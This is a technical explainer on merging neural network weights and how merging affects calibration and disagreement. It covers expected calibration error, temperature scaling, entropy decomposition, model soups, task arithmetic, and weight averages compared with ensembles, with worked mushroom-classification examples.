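# Weight merging and calibrated uncertainty: what averaging models does to their confidence and disagreement

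## What are calibrated uncertainty and weight merging?

Weight merging combines several trained neural networks into one by averaging or adding their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The networks must share an architecture so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the others. Merging needs no further training, and the merged model takes as much compute to run as a single model. Practitioners use merging to improve accuracy on one task, combine several skills in one model, and undo some side effects of fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on narrower data.

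Merging also changes what a user can learn about how far to trust an answer. Suppose five networks classify photographs of mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and for one photograph three answer "edible" and two answer "poisonous". A user who sees that split has a reason to check. If an engineer averages the five networks' weights, the merged network returns one answer with one probability, and the user no longer sees the disagreement. The merged network may well be more accurate than any of the five, but whether its probability still indicates doubt about this photograph depends on which kind of uncertainty one measures.

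### Confidence and calibration

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ answers into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The network's answer is the option with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Language models work the same way at each step, with the whole vocabulary as the list of options.

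Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as the condition that, among answers given with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is correct, for every $p$ between 0 and 1. Of 100 answers at confidence 0.8, then, 80 should be right. No finite test set can check this at every value of $p$, so the usual measure sorts answers into bins of similar confidence. With $n$ answers in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

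$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where acc is the share of correct answers in a bin and conf is the average confidence there. If a network gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are correct, the gap in that bin is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. If those are all its answers, the ECE is 0.20. Add another 100 answers at 60% confidence, 60 of them correct, and the ECE falls to 0.10, because half the answers now sit in a bin with no gap.

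In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) distinguish a language model's calibration on the next token (a word or piece of a word) from its calibration on answers to questions, which they call semantic calibration. A model may be well calibrated in one sense but not the other.

ECE has several limitations. A network that attaches confidence 0.7 to everything and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, yet its confidence doesn't help identify its errors. Gaps can also cancel inside a bin. Suppose a network answers 100 mushroom photographs at confidence 0.9, getting all 50 daylight pictures right and 40 of the 50 taken at dusk. Its accuracy is 90%, so the gap is zero, but it is overconfident at dusk. ECE also depends somewhat on where the bin edges fall, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge for one of their text datasets. Because ECE is an average, it can hide one very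 bad bin, so for high-risk uses they also give the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin.

Two other scores avoid bins altogether. Negative log-likelihood (NLL), or cross-entropy, is the average of $-\log p(\text{true answer})$ over the test set. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the probabilities and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 for the true answer and 0 for the rest:

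$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p_{ik} - y_{ik}\bigr)^2$$

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. In the earlier example of 100 answers at 90% confidence with 70 correct, if each question has two options, the NLL is 0.76 and the Brier score is 0.50. If the network had given the same answers at 70% confidence, the scores would have been 0.61 and 0.42. NLL penalizes confident errors without limit, because $-\log p$ goes to infinity as the probability $p$ of the true answer goes to zero, whereas the Brier score cannot exceed 2. Either score can improve when confidence comes to match accuracy, but also when the network gets better at telling easy cases from hard ones, so neither measures calibration alone.

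One explanation of overconfidence is that networks typically train by minimising NLL. Guo and colleagues point out that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by raising its confidence. That extra confidence isn't matched by higher accuracy on new examples.

### Temperature scaling

The standard repair divides every logit by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

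$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities towards $1/K$ each, and a temperature near 0 pushes the top answer's probability towards 1. Accuracy stays the same because the top answer never changes. If $z_a > z_b$ and $T$ is positive, then $z_a/T > z_b/T$; the exponential function preserves that order, and both probabilities have the same denominator. In the two-option example, confidence 0.9 corresponds to a logit gap of 2.20 and confidence 0.7 to a gap of 0.85, so $T \approx 2.6$ lowers the overconfident network's confidence to match its accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits preserves every top answer.

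Engineers fit $T$ by minimising NLL on labelled examples that the network did not train on. The loss is convex in $1/T$ and has a single minimum as long as the network gets at least one of the examples wrong. At that minimum, the loss equals the loss expected if the rescaled probabilities were correct. If the sample is so small that it contains no errors, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which makes the network certain of everything. Mattei and Loureiro suggest preventing this by forbidding temperatures below 1.

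### Calibration, confidence ranking and disagreement

Confidence ranking is how well a model's confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, whatever the level of confidence, which is what calibration concerns. A common measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help tell correct answers from wrong ones. A network that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. One that gives 0.99 to all its correct answers and 0.98 to all its mistakes has an AUROC of 1, but is badly calibrated if it makes many mistakes. Good ranking is enough to pick out the most doubtful tenth of cases for a human reviewer, but using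 the probabilities to calculate an expected loss requires calibration.

Temperature scaling corrects the level of confidence and mostly preserves the ranking of questions by confidence. The ranking cannot change when every question has two options, but it can change slightly when there are three or more. For example, suppose one question has probabilities 0.55, 0.449 and 0.001, and another has 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Confidence is higher on the first question. At $T = 0.5$, the confidences become 0.60 and 0.67, so the order reverses even though the top answer to each question stays the same.

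Disagreement is how much the outputs of two or more separately trained models differ on the same input. It can be measured, for example, as the share of models whose output differs from the majority or as the variance of the models' scores. A prediction ensemble runs several models on each input and combines their outputs, so disagreement can be measured from outputs it already produces. Some language model developers track disagreement among reward models, which score responses during training, as a sign that a high score may be spurious.

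Disagreement matters because uncertainty has more than one source. Some of it is noise in the data: a photograph may be so blurred that experts would label it differently, and more training examples would not help. Some comes from limited training: the mushroom is of a species that the training photographs hardly covered, and more examples would settle the matter. Statisticians name these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A single probability mixes them. Several models can partly separate them, through an identity for the entropy $H$, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all options are equally likely. If $k$ models give the distributions $p_1, \dots, p_k$ with average $\bar p$, then

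$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(p_i) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. The last term is disagreement. Suppose all five mushroom networks give "edible" a probability of 0.58. The total entropy is 0.680 and the disagreement is zero, as one would expect from a blurred picture. Now suppose three networks give 0.9 and two give 0.1. Their average is again 0.58 and the total is again 0.680, but the typical network's own entropy is only 0.325 and disagreement makes up the other 0.355. A reader who sees only the figure 0.58 cannot distinguish the two cases.

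The separation is imperfect because disagreement reflects only the effects of limited training that differ between runs. Five networks trained on the same flawed photographs can all make the same mistake and show no disagreement.

### Ways to merge

Write $f(x, \theta)$ for the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on input $x$, $\theta_0$ for the weights at which fine-tuning starts, and $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ for the weights of $k$ fine-tuned models. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, set two formulas side by side:

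$$\text{ensemble: } \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(x, \theta_i) \qquad\qquad \text{uniform soup: } f\Bigl(x, \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i\Bigr)$$

A model soup here is a plain average of the weights of models fine-tuned from one starting point on the same task, usually with different random seeds, learning rates or other training settings. The averaging happens once, in advance, so only one network has to run, whereas an ensemble runs all $k$ networks and averages their logits.

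Some of those settings produce poor models that would make the average worse. To keep these out, Wortsman and colleagues build a "greedy soup". They sort the models by accuracy on held-out data, start with the best, and add each further model only if the average's accuracy does not fall. The result is at least as accurate on the held-out data as the best single model, but because the method tests only accuracy, it offers no such guarantee for confidence.

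With two models, one can take any point on the straight line between them:

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_a + \lambda\,\theta_b$$

This is linear interpolation, and $\lambda$ is the merge coefficient. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) merges a tuned language model with its base version, where $\lambda = 0$ is the base model and $\lambda = 1$ is the tuned one.

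Models fine-tuned on different tasks call for a different recipe, since an equal average dilutes each skill. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtract the starting weights from each fine-tuned model to get a task vector $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$. They then add scaled task vectors back to the start:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{k} \tau_i$$

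Subtracting a task vector weakens a skill or removes an unwanted behaviour. With $\lambda = 1/k$ the formula reduces to a uniform average of the fine-tuned models. Engineers choose $\lambda$ on held-out data and often pick a value above $1/k$. At $\lambda = 0.4$, a recommended default, a merge of eight tasks moves 3.2 times as far from the starting weights as the uniform average does. Unlike a soup, task arithmetic can therefore produce a model well outside the region that the original models span.

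Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) follows an arc where linear interpolation follows a straight line:

$$\text{slerp}(\theta_a, \theta_b; \lambda) = \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_a + \frac{\sin(\lambda\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_b$$

Here $\Omega$ is the angle between the two weight vectors. The midpoint of two equally long vectors at a right angle has only 71% of their length, and if the vectors point in nearly opposite directions, the midpoint almost vanishes, a problem that *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization* (2024) raises. SLERP is used because it keeps the full length. The two formulas give nearly the same result for vectors that are almost parallel, as the full weights of two models fine-tuned from the same start usually are, because fine-tuning moves them so little. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors from different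 tasks are typically close to perpendicular, so the choice of formula matters more when SLERP is applied to task vectors, as in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* (2024). SLERP takes two models at a time, so larger merges apply it repeatedly, and *SimMerge* (2026), a study of how to choose merge recipes, shows that the order in which the models are merged affects the result.

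Two refinements of task arithmetic are common in the literature. TIES (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023, *TIES-Merging*) keeps only the largest entries of each task vector, picks the sign with the greater total magnitude for each weight, and averages the entries with that sign. DARE (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023, *Language Models are Super Mario*) sets a random share $p$ of each task vector to zero and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$, which keeps the expected change the same.

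### Why a shared starting point makes averaging work

Averaging the weights of two good networks does not necessarily produce a good network. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute $\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$, which equals $x$, using incoming weights of 1 and −1 and outgoing weights of 1 and −1. Swapping the two neurons reverses the sign of all four weights but leaves the function unchanged. Averaging the two versions makes every weight zero, so the output is zero for every input. Large networks have an enormous number of such equivalent arrangements, and nothing ensures that two training runs starting from different random weights will reach the same one.

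Whether two networks can be averaged is a property of the line between them. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measure the height of the error barrier on that line. With $\mathcal{E}(W)$ for the error rate of a network with weights $W$, the barrier is

$$\max_{\alpha \in [0,1]} \mathcal{E}\bigl(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha) W_2\bigr) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathcal{E}(W_1) + \mathcal{E}(W_2)\bigr)$$

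Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier between them is about zero. In practice, Frankle and colleagues accept anything below two percentage points. They made two copies of a randomly initialised image classifier and trained them with the data in different orders. In all but the smallest network, error partway along the line rose to the level of random guessing, which is the highest the barrier could be. When they trained the network before copying it, the barrier was gone if they made the copies after 3% of training for a small network on the CIFAR-10 images, or after 20% for a larger one on ImageNet. Early training evidently determines which region of low error a network ends up in, and copies made after that point end up in the same one.

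Fine-tuning starts long after that point. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned pairs of networks from the same ImageNet weights on chest X-rays and several kinds of pictures, and found no barrier within each pair. Pairs trained from random weights had clear barriers, even when both networks started from the same ones. The weights of the fine-tuned pairs were also much closer together. On clip art, the distance between them was 178, compared with 822 for pairs trained from scratch. The fine-tuned pairs also made more similar mistakes, with fewer cases in which one network was right and the other wrong. This similarity is a drawback for estimating uncertainty, because the shared starting weights that make averaging possible also reduce the networks' disagreement before they are merged.

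On language tasks, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that models fine-tuned from the same weights can still settle in a small number of separate regions, with different ways of generalising in each. High learning rates can also carry a model out of the common region, which is one reason for the greedy soup. The barrier measures only error. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten changes its confidence but none of its answers, so networks along a line where error stays flat may still differ greatly in confidence.

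### A second meaning of "calibration"

Many papers on merging use the word "calibration" for something unrelated to confidence. *FEATCAL* (2026) adjusts the merged weights layer by layer to shrink the difference between the merged model's internal features and those of the specialist model for a task, on the same input. *Error-Subspace Calibration for Multi-Task Model Merging* (Cho, Cho and Yun, 2026) presents ESCal, which has the same purpose but leaves the merged weights as they are and trains small correction modules between the layers. Cho and colleagues describe a family of these "post-merging calibration" methods, including Surgery, SurgeryV2 and ProbSurgery. The phrase "calibration set" also has two meanings, since in work on temperature scaling it refers to labelled examples for fitting $T$, and in ESCal to 64 unlabelled inputs per task for comparing features.

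Realigning features may greatly raise accuracy without bringing confidence any closer to it. For example, a specialist that is 80% accurate at 99% confidence has a gap of 0.19, and a merged model that perfectly reproduced its features and outputs would have the same gap.

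## Why is averaging weights different from averaging predictions?

If a network's logits depend linearly on its weights, averaging the weights of several models gives the same logits as averaging their outputs. Deep networks are not linear in their weights, but models fine-tuned from the same starting point may have weights close enough that the two methods give similar results. Even then, the merged model returns only the average, which doesn't show how much the individual models' outputs varied.

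### Three averages of two classifiers

Suppose two networks classify a photographed mushroom as edible or inedible. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on $z$, the "edible" logit minus the "inedible" logit, and the probability of "edible" is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The first network gives $z = +4$, a probability of 0.982. The second gives $z = -2$, a probability of 0.119. Their predictions disagree, and both have fairly high confidence.

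Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.551, while averaging the two logits gives +1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.731. If both networks are linear models, so that $z = w \cdot x$ for a list of image features $x$, averaging their weights gives the same result as averaging their logits.

Averaging logits is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities for each option and rescaling the results to sum to one. It gives confident members more influence than averaging probabilities does, because a logit grows without limit as a probability approaches 1. If three networks give logits of +4, −1.5 and −1.5 for "edible", the average logit is +0.33, which favours "edible", but the average probability of "edible" is 0.449, which favours "poisonous". In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026), which combines separate models for different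 kinds of input, logit averaging was the most accurate method at every ensemble size. Probability averaging was the least accurate, and temperature-scaling the models before averaging their probabilities gave results in between.

The two averages also differ in confidence. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) shows that an average of probabilities is never more confident than its members are on average. This is because no member can give the ensemble's answer a higher probability than it gives its own top answer. In the example, the members' confidences in their own answers are 0.982 and 0.881, with a mean of 0.931, while the ensemble's confidence is 0.551. If the members are well calibrated and the ensemble is more accurate than they are, the ensemble must therefore be underconfident overall.

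This limit does not apply to logit averaging or to merging. If the two logits were +4 and +2, the members' average confidence would again be 0.931, but a merged linear model would have a logit of +3 and a confidence of 0.953. When linear models with two options agree on the answer, the merged model is always at least as confident as its members are on average. Averaging probabilities therefore reduces overconfidence more than merging does, at least in this simple case.

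### When a merge approximates an ensemble

A Taylor expansion shows how far the linear result carries over to other networks. Write $\bar\theta$ for the average of the members' weights and $\Delta_i = \theta_i - \bar\theta$ for member $i$'s distance from it. For a fixed input, each member's logit is

$$f(\theta_i) = f(\bar\theta) + \nabla f(\bar\theta)\cdot\Delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta_i^{\top}\nabla^2 f(\bar\theta)\,\Delta_i + \dots$$

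The gradient $\nabla f$ is the rate at which the logit changes with each weight, and $\nabla^2 f$ is the curvature, or how those rates themselves change. The distances $\Delta_i$ sum to zero because $\bar\theta$ is their average. When one averages over the $k$ members, the gradient terms therefore cancel, leaving

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(\theta_i) - f(\bar\theta) \approx \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Delta_i^{\top}\nabla^2 f(\bar\theta)\,\Delta_i$$

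The left side is the gap between the logit ensemble and the merged model, and it scales with the square of the distances. The disagreement between two members is approximately $\nabla f(\bar\theta)\cdot(\Delta_i - \Delta_j)$, which scales linearly with the distances. Halving all the distances therefore halves the disagreement but cuts the gap to a quarter.

This argument comes from *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018), which applies it to probabilities. It holds for any smooth output, but the softmax adds its own curvature. In the mushroom example, a merged linear model matches the logit ensemble exactly but differs from the probability ensemble by 0.18. If the two logits were closer, at +1.3 and +0.7, the members' probabilities would still differ by 0.118, but the merged model would differ from their average by only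 0.004.

Izmailov and colleagues tested the approximation on networks saved at intervals during one training run on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The probabilities predicted by consecutive networks differed by 0.126 on average, measured as the length of the difference between the two lists of probabilities. Those of the weight average and the ensemble differed by 0.079. Consecutive networks chose the same label for at most 87.33% of images, while the weight average and the ensemble agreed on 95.26%. The weight average was closer to the ensemble than consecutive networks were to each other, but 0.079 is more than half of 0.126, so the second-order error was far from negligible even for networks from a single run.

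The size of the error depends on curvature, which arises partly because layers multiply one another's weights. The smallest two-layer network has one weight $u$ in the first layer and one weight $v$ in the second, so that its logit for the mushroom photograph is $z = uv$. If the first network has weights (2, 2) and the second has (1, −2), their logits are +4 and −2, as before. The averaged weights are (1.5, 0), which give a logit of 0 and a probability of 0.5, whereas the logit ensemble gives +1. If the second network instead had weights (−1, 2), it would compute the same function, but the averaged weights would be (0.5, 2) and the merged logit would be +1. The merged model's output therefore depends on more than the members' outputs.

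For two models, Wortsman and colleagues derive an exact expression for this gap. With $\theta(\lambda)$ as the point a share $\lambda$ of the way from $\theta_a$ to $\theta_b$,

$$f^{\text{ens}}_\lambda - f^{\text{soup}}_\lambda = \int_0^1 w_\lambda(\tau)\,\frac{d^2 f(\theta(\tau))}{d\tau^2}\,d\tau, \qquad w_\lambda(\tau) = \min\{(1-\lambda)\tau,\ \lambda(1-\tau)\}$$

The gap is a weighted total of the logit's curvature along the whole line between the two models, and curvature near the merged model counts most. The formula holds for any smooth logit, however far apart the two models are. At the midpoint, the weights $w_\lambda$ add up to 1/8. For the networks with weights (2, 2) and (1, −2), the logit along the line is $4 - 10\tau + 4\tau^2$, whose second derivative is 8, so the gap is 8 × 1/8 = 1, as calculated above.

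*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the success of weight averaging to linear mode connectivity, which means that error stays low along the straight line between the models' weights. The logits can still have high curvature, changing at an uneven rate along that line, so a merged model may perform well without reproducing the ensemble's outputs.

*BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of averaging on networks trained from different random weights, where there is less reason to expect them to agree. The researchers trained pairs of wide image classifiers on CIFAR-10, then reordered the neurons of one network in each pair to match the other's as closely as possible. A small step in weight space from the first network towards the second moved the logits in a very different direction from a step towards the second network's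 logits. Mixing the weights also brought the output distribution only slightly closer to that of an ensemble that averages the two networks' logits equally. The next table gives the results for each kind of averaging, with the mixing coefficients chosen to maximise accuracy on separate validation images.

| Method | Accuracy, fully trained | NLL, fully trained | ECE, fully trained | ECE, after 60 of 250 epochs |
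|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.96% | 0.235 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| Average of weights | 95.16% | 0.222 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| Average of logits | 95.79% | 0.185 | 0.026 | 0.014 |
| Average of probabilities | 95.74% | 0.167 | 0.015 | 0.020 |

For the fully trained networks, averaging weights improved accuracy by about a quarter as much as averaging logits did, and it barely changed the ECE. One probable reason is that accuracy along the line between the networks peaked about a tenth of the way in from each end, so the best weight mix was mostly a single network. Averaging probabilities gave the lowest ECE at the end of training but not at epoch 60. This may be because the networks became more overconfident as training went on, since the loss of confidence that Wu and Gales describe helps overconfident networks but can make others underconfident. These figures cannot confirm that explanation,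 because ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

### Where the disagreement goes

The entropy identity from the previous section measures the disagreement that a merge leaves out. The mushroom ensemble's average probability of 0.551 has an entropy of 0.688 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), close to the two-option maximum of 0.693. The two members have entropies of 0.090 and 0.365, with a mean of 0.228, and the remaining 0.460 is disagreement. Two-thirds of the ensemble's uncertainty therefore comes from disagreement between its members, and the rest comes from the uncertainty in their individual predictions.

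The merged linear model has one distribution, 0.731 to 0.269, with an entropy of 0.582. Applying the identity to a single distribution gives a disagreement of zero, because the distribution equals its own average. Nor does the figure of 0.582 match either the ensemble's total entropy or the members' mean entropy. It is the entropy of a network that is moderately unsure, and many different pairs of networks would produce it:

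| Members' logits | Average of probabilities | Merged linear model | Mean member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 0 |
| +4 and −2 | 0.551 | 0.731 | 0.228 | 0.460 |
| +11 and −9 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.001 | 0.692 |

The two networks share the same mild doubt in the first row and are almost certain of opposite answers in the last, yet the merged model's output is identical in all three rows. Averaging probabilities partly reflects the disagreement, since the average moves towards 0.5. Temperature scaling the merged model cannot recover the difference between the rows, because any function of the merged logit gives the same result for all three.

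The Taylor expansion leads to the same conclusion for networks that are only approximately linear. To leading order, the variance of the members' logits is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(\nabla f(\bar\theta)\cdot\Delta_i\bigr)^2$$

In the example, the logits lie 3 above and 3 below their average, so their variance is 9. The gradient terms that make the members differ cancel in the average, so the expansion shows that a merge estimates the members' average well but omits the largest part of their differences. The merged network still has a gradient for each input, but the $\Delta_i$ cannot be recovered from $\bar\theta$ alone. An engineer who also stores the $\Delta_i$, or a summary of how they vary, can estimate the spread, and some methods of posterior sampling rely on this.

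Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, measured the effect of averaging weights on Laya, a small language model that answers multiple-choice questions in one pass. They fine-tuned two copies with different random seeds, and the copies gave different answers to 8.3% of 1,065 test questions. The merged model, an equal average of the two copies' weights, differed from one copy on 4.2% of questions and from the other on 4.7%. These figures add up to 8.9%, and 8.3% is the minimum possible, because the merged model must differ from at least one copy wherever the two disagree. It therefore gave an answer neither copy had given on at most 0.6% of questions, and matched one copy or the other on nearly all the disputed ones. Anyone running both copies could have picked out the about 88 disputed questions for review, but the merged model's answers don't show which questions those are.

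The merged model might still show low confidence on some of the inputs where its members disagree, because a network halfway between them will often have a logit near zero. This works when the members' logits are of similar size, such as +3 and −3. It fails when one logit is sufficiently larger than the other, as with +11 and −9 in the table, which average to +1 and give a merged confidence of 0.731. To find out how often each case arises, one has to measure confidence ranking for the particular merged model.

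### Comparing the losses of a soup and an ensemble

If a merged model differs from an ensemble, one would like to know when it is worse. Wortsman and colleagues give an approximation for two models. Let $\mathcal{L}^{\text{soup}}_\lambda$ be the merged model's expected cross-entropy loss and $\mathcal{L}^{\text{ens}}_\lambda$ that of a logit ensemble with the same coefficient. Then

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{soup}}_\lambda - \mathcal{L}^{\text{ens}}_\lambda \approx \frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2}{d\lambda^2}\mathcal{L}^{\text{soup}}_\lambda + \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\text{Var}_{Y}\bigl[\Delta f_Y(x)\bigr]\right)$$

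Here $\Delta f_Y(x)$ is the difference between the two models' logits for answer $Y$, and the variance is over answers drawn from the merged model's probabilities. The factor $\beta$ multiplies all logits and is the inverse of a temperature. A positive result means the ensemble has a lower loss than the merged model.

The curvature term, which has the minus sign, describes the shape of the loss along the line between the models. If the loss forms a valley there, its second derivative is positive, and the term favours the merged model. The variance term is never negative, so it can only favour the ensemble. It is large when the models' logits differ and the merged model is unsure which answer is right, and small when the two models are nearly the same or the merged model is very confident. For instance, logits of +10 and +4 are as far apart as +4 and −2, but the first pair gives a merged confidence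 of 0.999 and a variance of only 0.03.

In the mushroom example, $\lambda = 1/2$ and $\beta = 1$. Going from the first network to the second changes the logit by −6. For a merged linear model, the variance and the second derivative of the loss are both $36 \times 0.731 \times 0.269 = 7.08$, whether the mushroom is edible or poisonous. The two terms cancel, so the predicted difference is zero. This is correct because a merged linear model and a logit ensemble give the same logits.

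The loss can curve along the line because cross-entropy is a curved function of the logits and because the logits may follow a curve as the weights change. The variance term equals the part due to cross-entropy and cancels it, so the formula measures only the curvature of the logits, which also separated the merge from the ensemble in the Taylor expansion. A valley in the loss is therefore not enough to show that a merge will beat an ensemble, since the linear example has such a valley and the two methods tie.

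With the two-layer networks from earlier, the terms no longer cancel. The merged logit is 0 and the variance is 36 × 0.25 = 9. If the mushroom is edible, the second derivative of the loss is 5, so the formula predicts that the merged model's loss is higher by (9 − 5)/8 = 0.50. The true difference is 0.38. If the mushroom is poisonous, the second derivative is 13, the predicted difference is −0.50 and the true difference is −0.62. Even though these networks are far apart, the formula predicts the correct direction in both cases, but the size only roughly.

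Wortsman and colleagues checked the approximation on 21 pairs of models, most of them fine-tuned versions of CLIP, an image classifier that learned from pictures paired with text. Its predictions correlated strongly with the true differences in loss and error, except when the pairs included models fine-tuned at the highest learning rate, which moves the weights furthest. They fitted $\beta$ separately for each merged model and test set, and the predictions were much worse with $\beta$ fixed at 1. The comparison therefore applies to merged models whose overall level of confidence has already been corrected. A merged model may match an ensemble in this sense and still be badly calibrated when used without a fitted temperature. In the same study, ensembles improved calibration, but merged models did not have the same effect.

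A weight-averaged model only approximates an ensemble, and it can be less or more accurate. A uniform soup of 72 CLIP models scored 79.97% on ImageNet, compared with 81.19% for the logit ensemble. On five test sets with altered or unusual images, the soup scored slightly higher, with 51.45% against 50.77%.

### Bias, variance, covariance and locality

Why should averaging weights reduce error at all? Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, answer by extending a standard result about ensembles. They treat training as a random process, with a different outcome for each choice of data order, seed and settings. For squared error and noise-free labels, the expected error of an average of $M$ models is

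$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[b^2 + \frac{v + (M-1)\,c}{M}\right] + O(\bar\Delta^2)$$

- Bias ($b$) is the difference between the correct output and the average output over all possible training runs.
- Variance ($v$) is how much one run's output varies around that average.
- Covariance ($c$) is the extent to which two runs being averaged err in the same direction.
- Locality is the last term, where $\bar\Delta^2$ is the expected squared distance from the averaged weights to the member furthest away.

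An ensemble's output is a mean of $M$ random outputs. The first step of the proof is to expand the square of this mean, which gives $M$ variance terms and $M(M-1)$ covariance terms, each divided by $M^2$. The second step is to replace the ensemble with the weight average using the Taylor argument, which adds the locality term. The result holds on average over training runs, so a particular merge may do better or worse.

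Suppose that training produces logits of +4 and −2 for the mushroom photograph equally often, and that the correct output is +3. The average output is +1, so the squared bias is 4. The variance is 9, so a single model has an expected squared error of 13. Averaging doesn't remove the bias, because every run shares it, but it can reduce the variance. If five models are independent and their merge behaves like an ensemble, the variance falls to 9/5 and the total error to 5.8. If each pair of models instead has a covariance of 4.5, the total for five models is 9.4, and no number of models can bring it below 8.5.

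Reducing covariance tends to reduce locality, because the changes in training that make models err differently also tend to push their weights apart. Ramé and colleagues show this with OfficeHome, a collection of images in four styles. They trained on three of the styles and tested on the fourth, art, averaging 20 models at a time. With a shared starting point and moderate variation in training settings, the weight average scored 67.3% and the ensemble 66.1%. When the final layers started from different random weights, the ensemble benefited from the extra variety and rose to 67.5%, while the weight average fell to 65.0%. With extreme training settings, both did worse, but the weight average fell much further, to 56.6%, while the ensemble scored 64.3%.

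The decomposition shows that merging can reduce variance, but that variance can't be estimated from the merged model alone. In the independent case, if an engineer repeated the whole procedure with five new models each time, the merged logit for the photograph would have a variance of 1.8, compared with 9 for a single model. Merging therefore improves reliability, but estimating either variance for this photograph requires at least two outputs, and one merged model produces only one.

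The same is true of cross-entropy for a single pair of models. If the mushroom is edible, the two members' losses are 0.018 and 2.127, with a mean of 1.073, and the merged linear model's loss is 0.313. If it is poisonous, the members' mean loss is 2.073 and the merged model's is 1.313. In both cases, the merged model's loss is 0.759 lower than the members' mean. This improvement equals the average KL divergence from the merged distribution to the members' distributions, so it measures their disagreement. If both members had given a logit of +1, the merged probability would still have been 0.731 but the improvement would have been zero, so the merged probability does not show how much the members disagreed.

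The loss of disagreement is likely to be greatest on unfamiliar inputs, where disagreement between separate models would be most useful as a warning. In a simplified model of very wide networks, Ramé and colleagues prove that the variance between training runs grows as test inputs move away from the training data. They explain that weight averaging helps on new kinds of images because there is more variance to remove. When the relation between inputs and correct labels changes instead, bias dominates, and averaging does not help.

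## Are averages of models trained on the same task well calibrated?

Studies disagree on whether averaging improves calibration. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging fine-tuned image classifiers made them more accurate but no better calibrated. Another study that year found that averaging networks trained from separate random weights improved calibration but not accuracy. Averaging weights from a single training run usually gives a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the final network of an ordinary run.

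If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. A merge can then lower the ECE by raising accuracy more than confidence, or by lowering confidence more than accuracy. Suppose each member is 70% accurate with an average confidence of 90%, which gives an ECE of 0.20. A merge that raises accuracy to 72% and confidence to 92% has the same ECE. If accuracy instead fell to 68% and confidence to 75%, the ECE would improve to 0.07 even though the merge classifies less accurately than its members.

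### Soups of models that differ only in random seed

Training settings can affect calibration, so Wortsman and colleagues held them fixed. They fine-tuned the same CLIP model 20 times, changing only the random seed, and compared the uniform soup, which averages the 20 models' weights, with an ensemble that averages their logits. Both were more accurate than a single model, but only the ensemble was better calibrated. They plot the expected calibration error but don't give a table of values.

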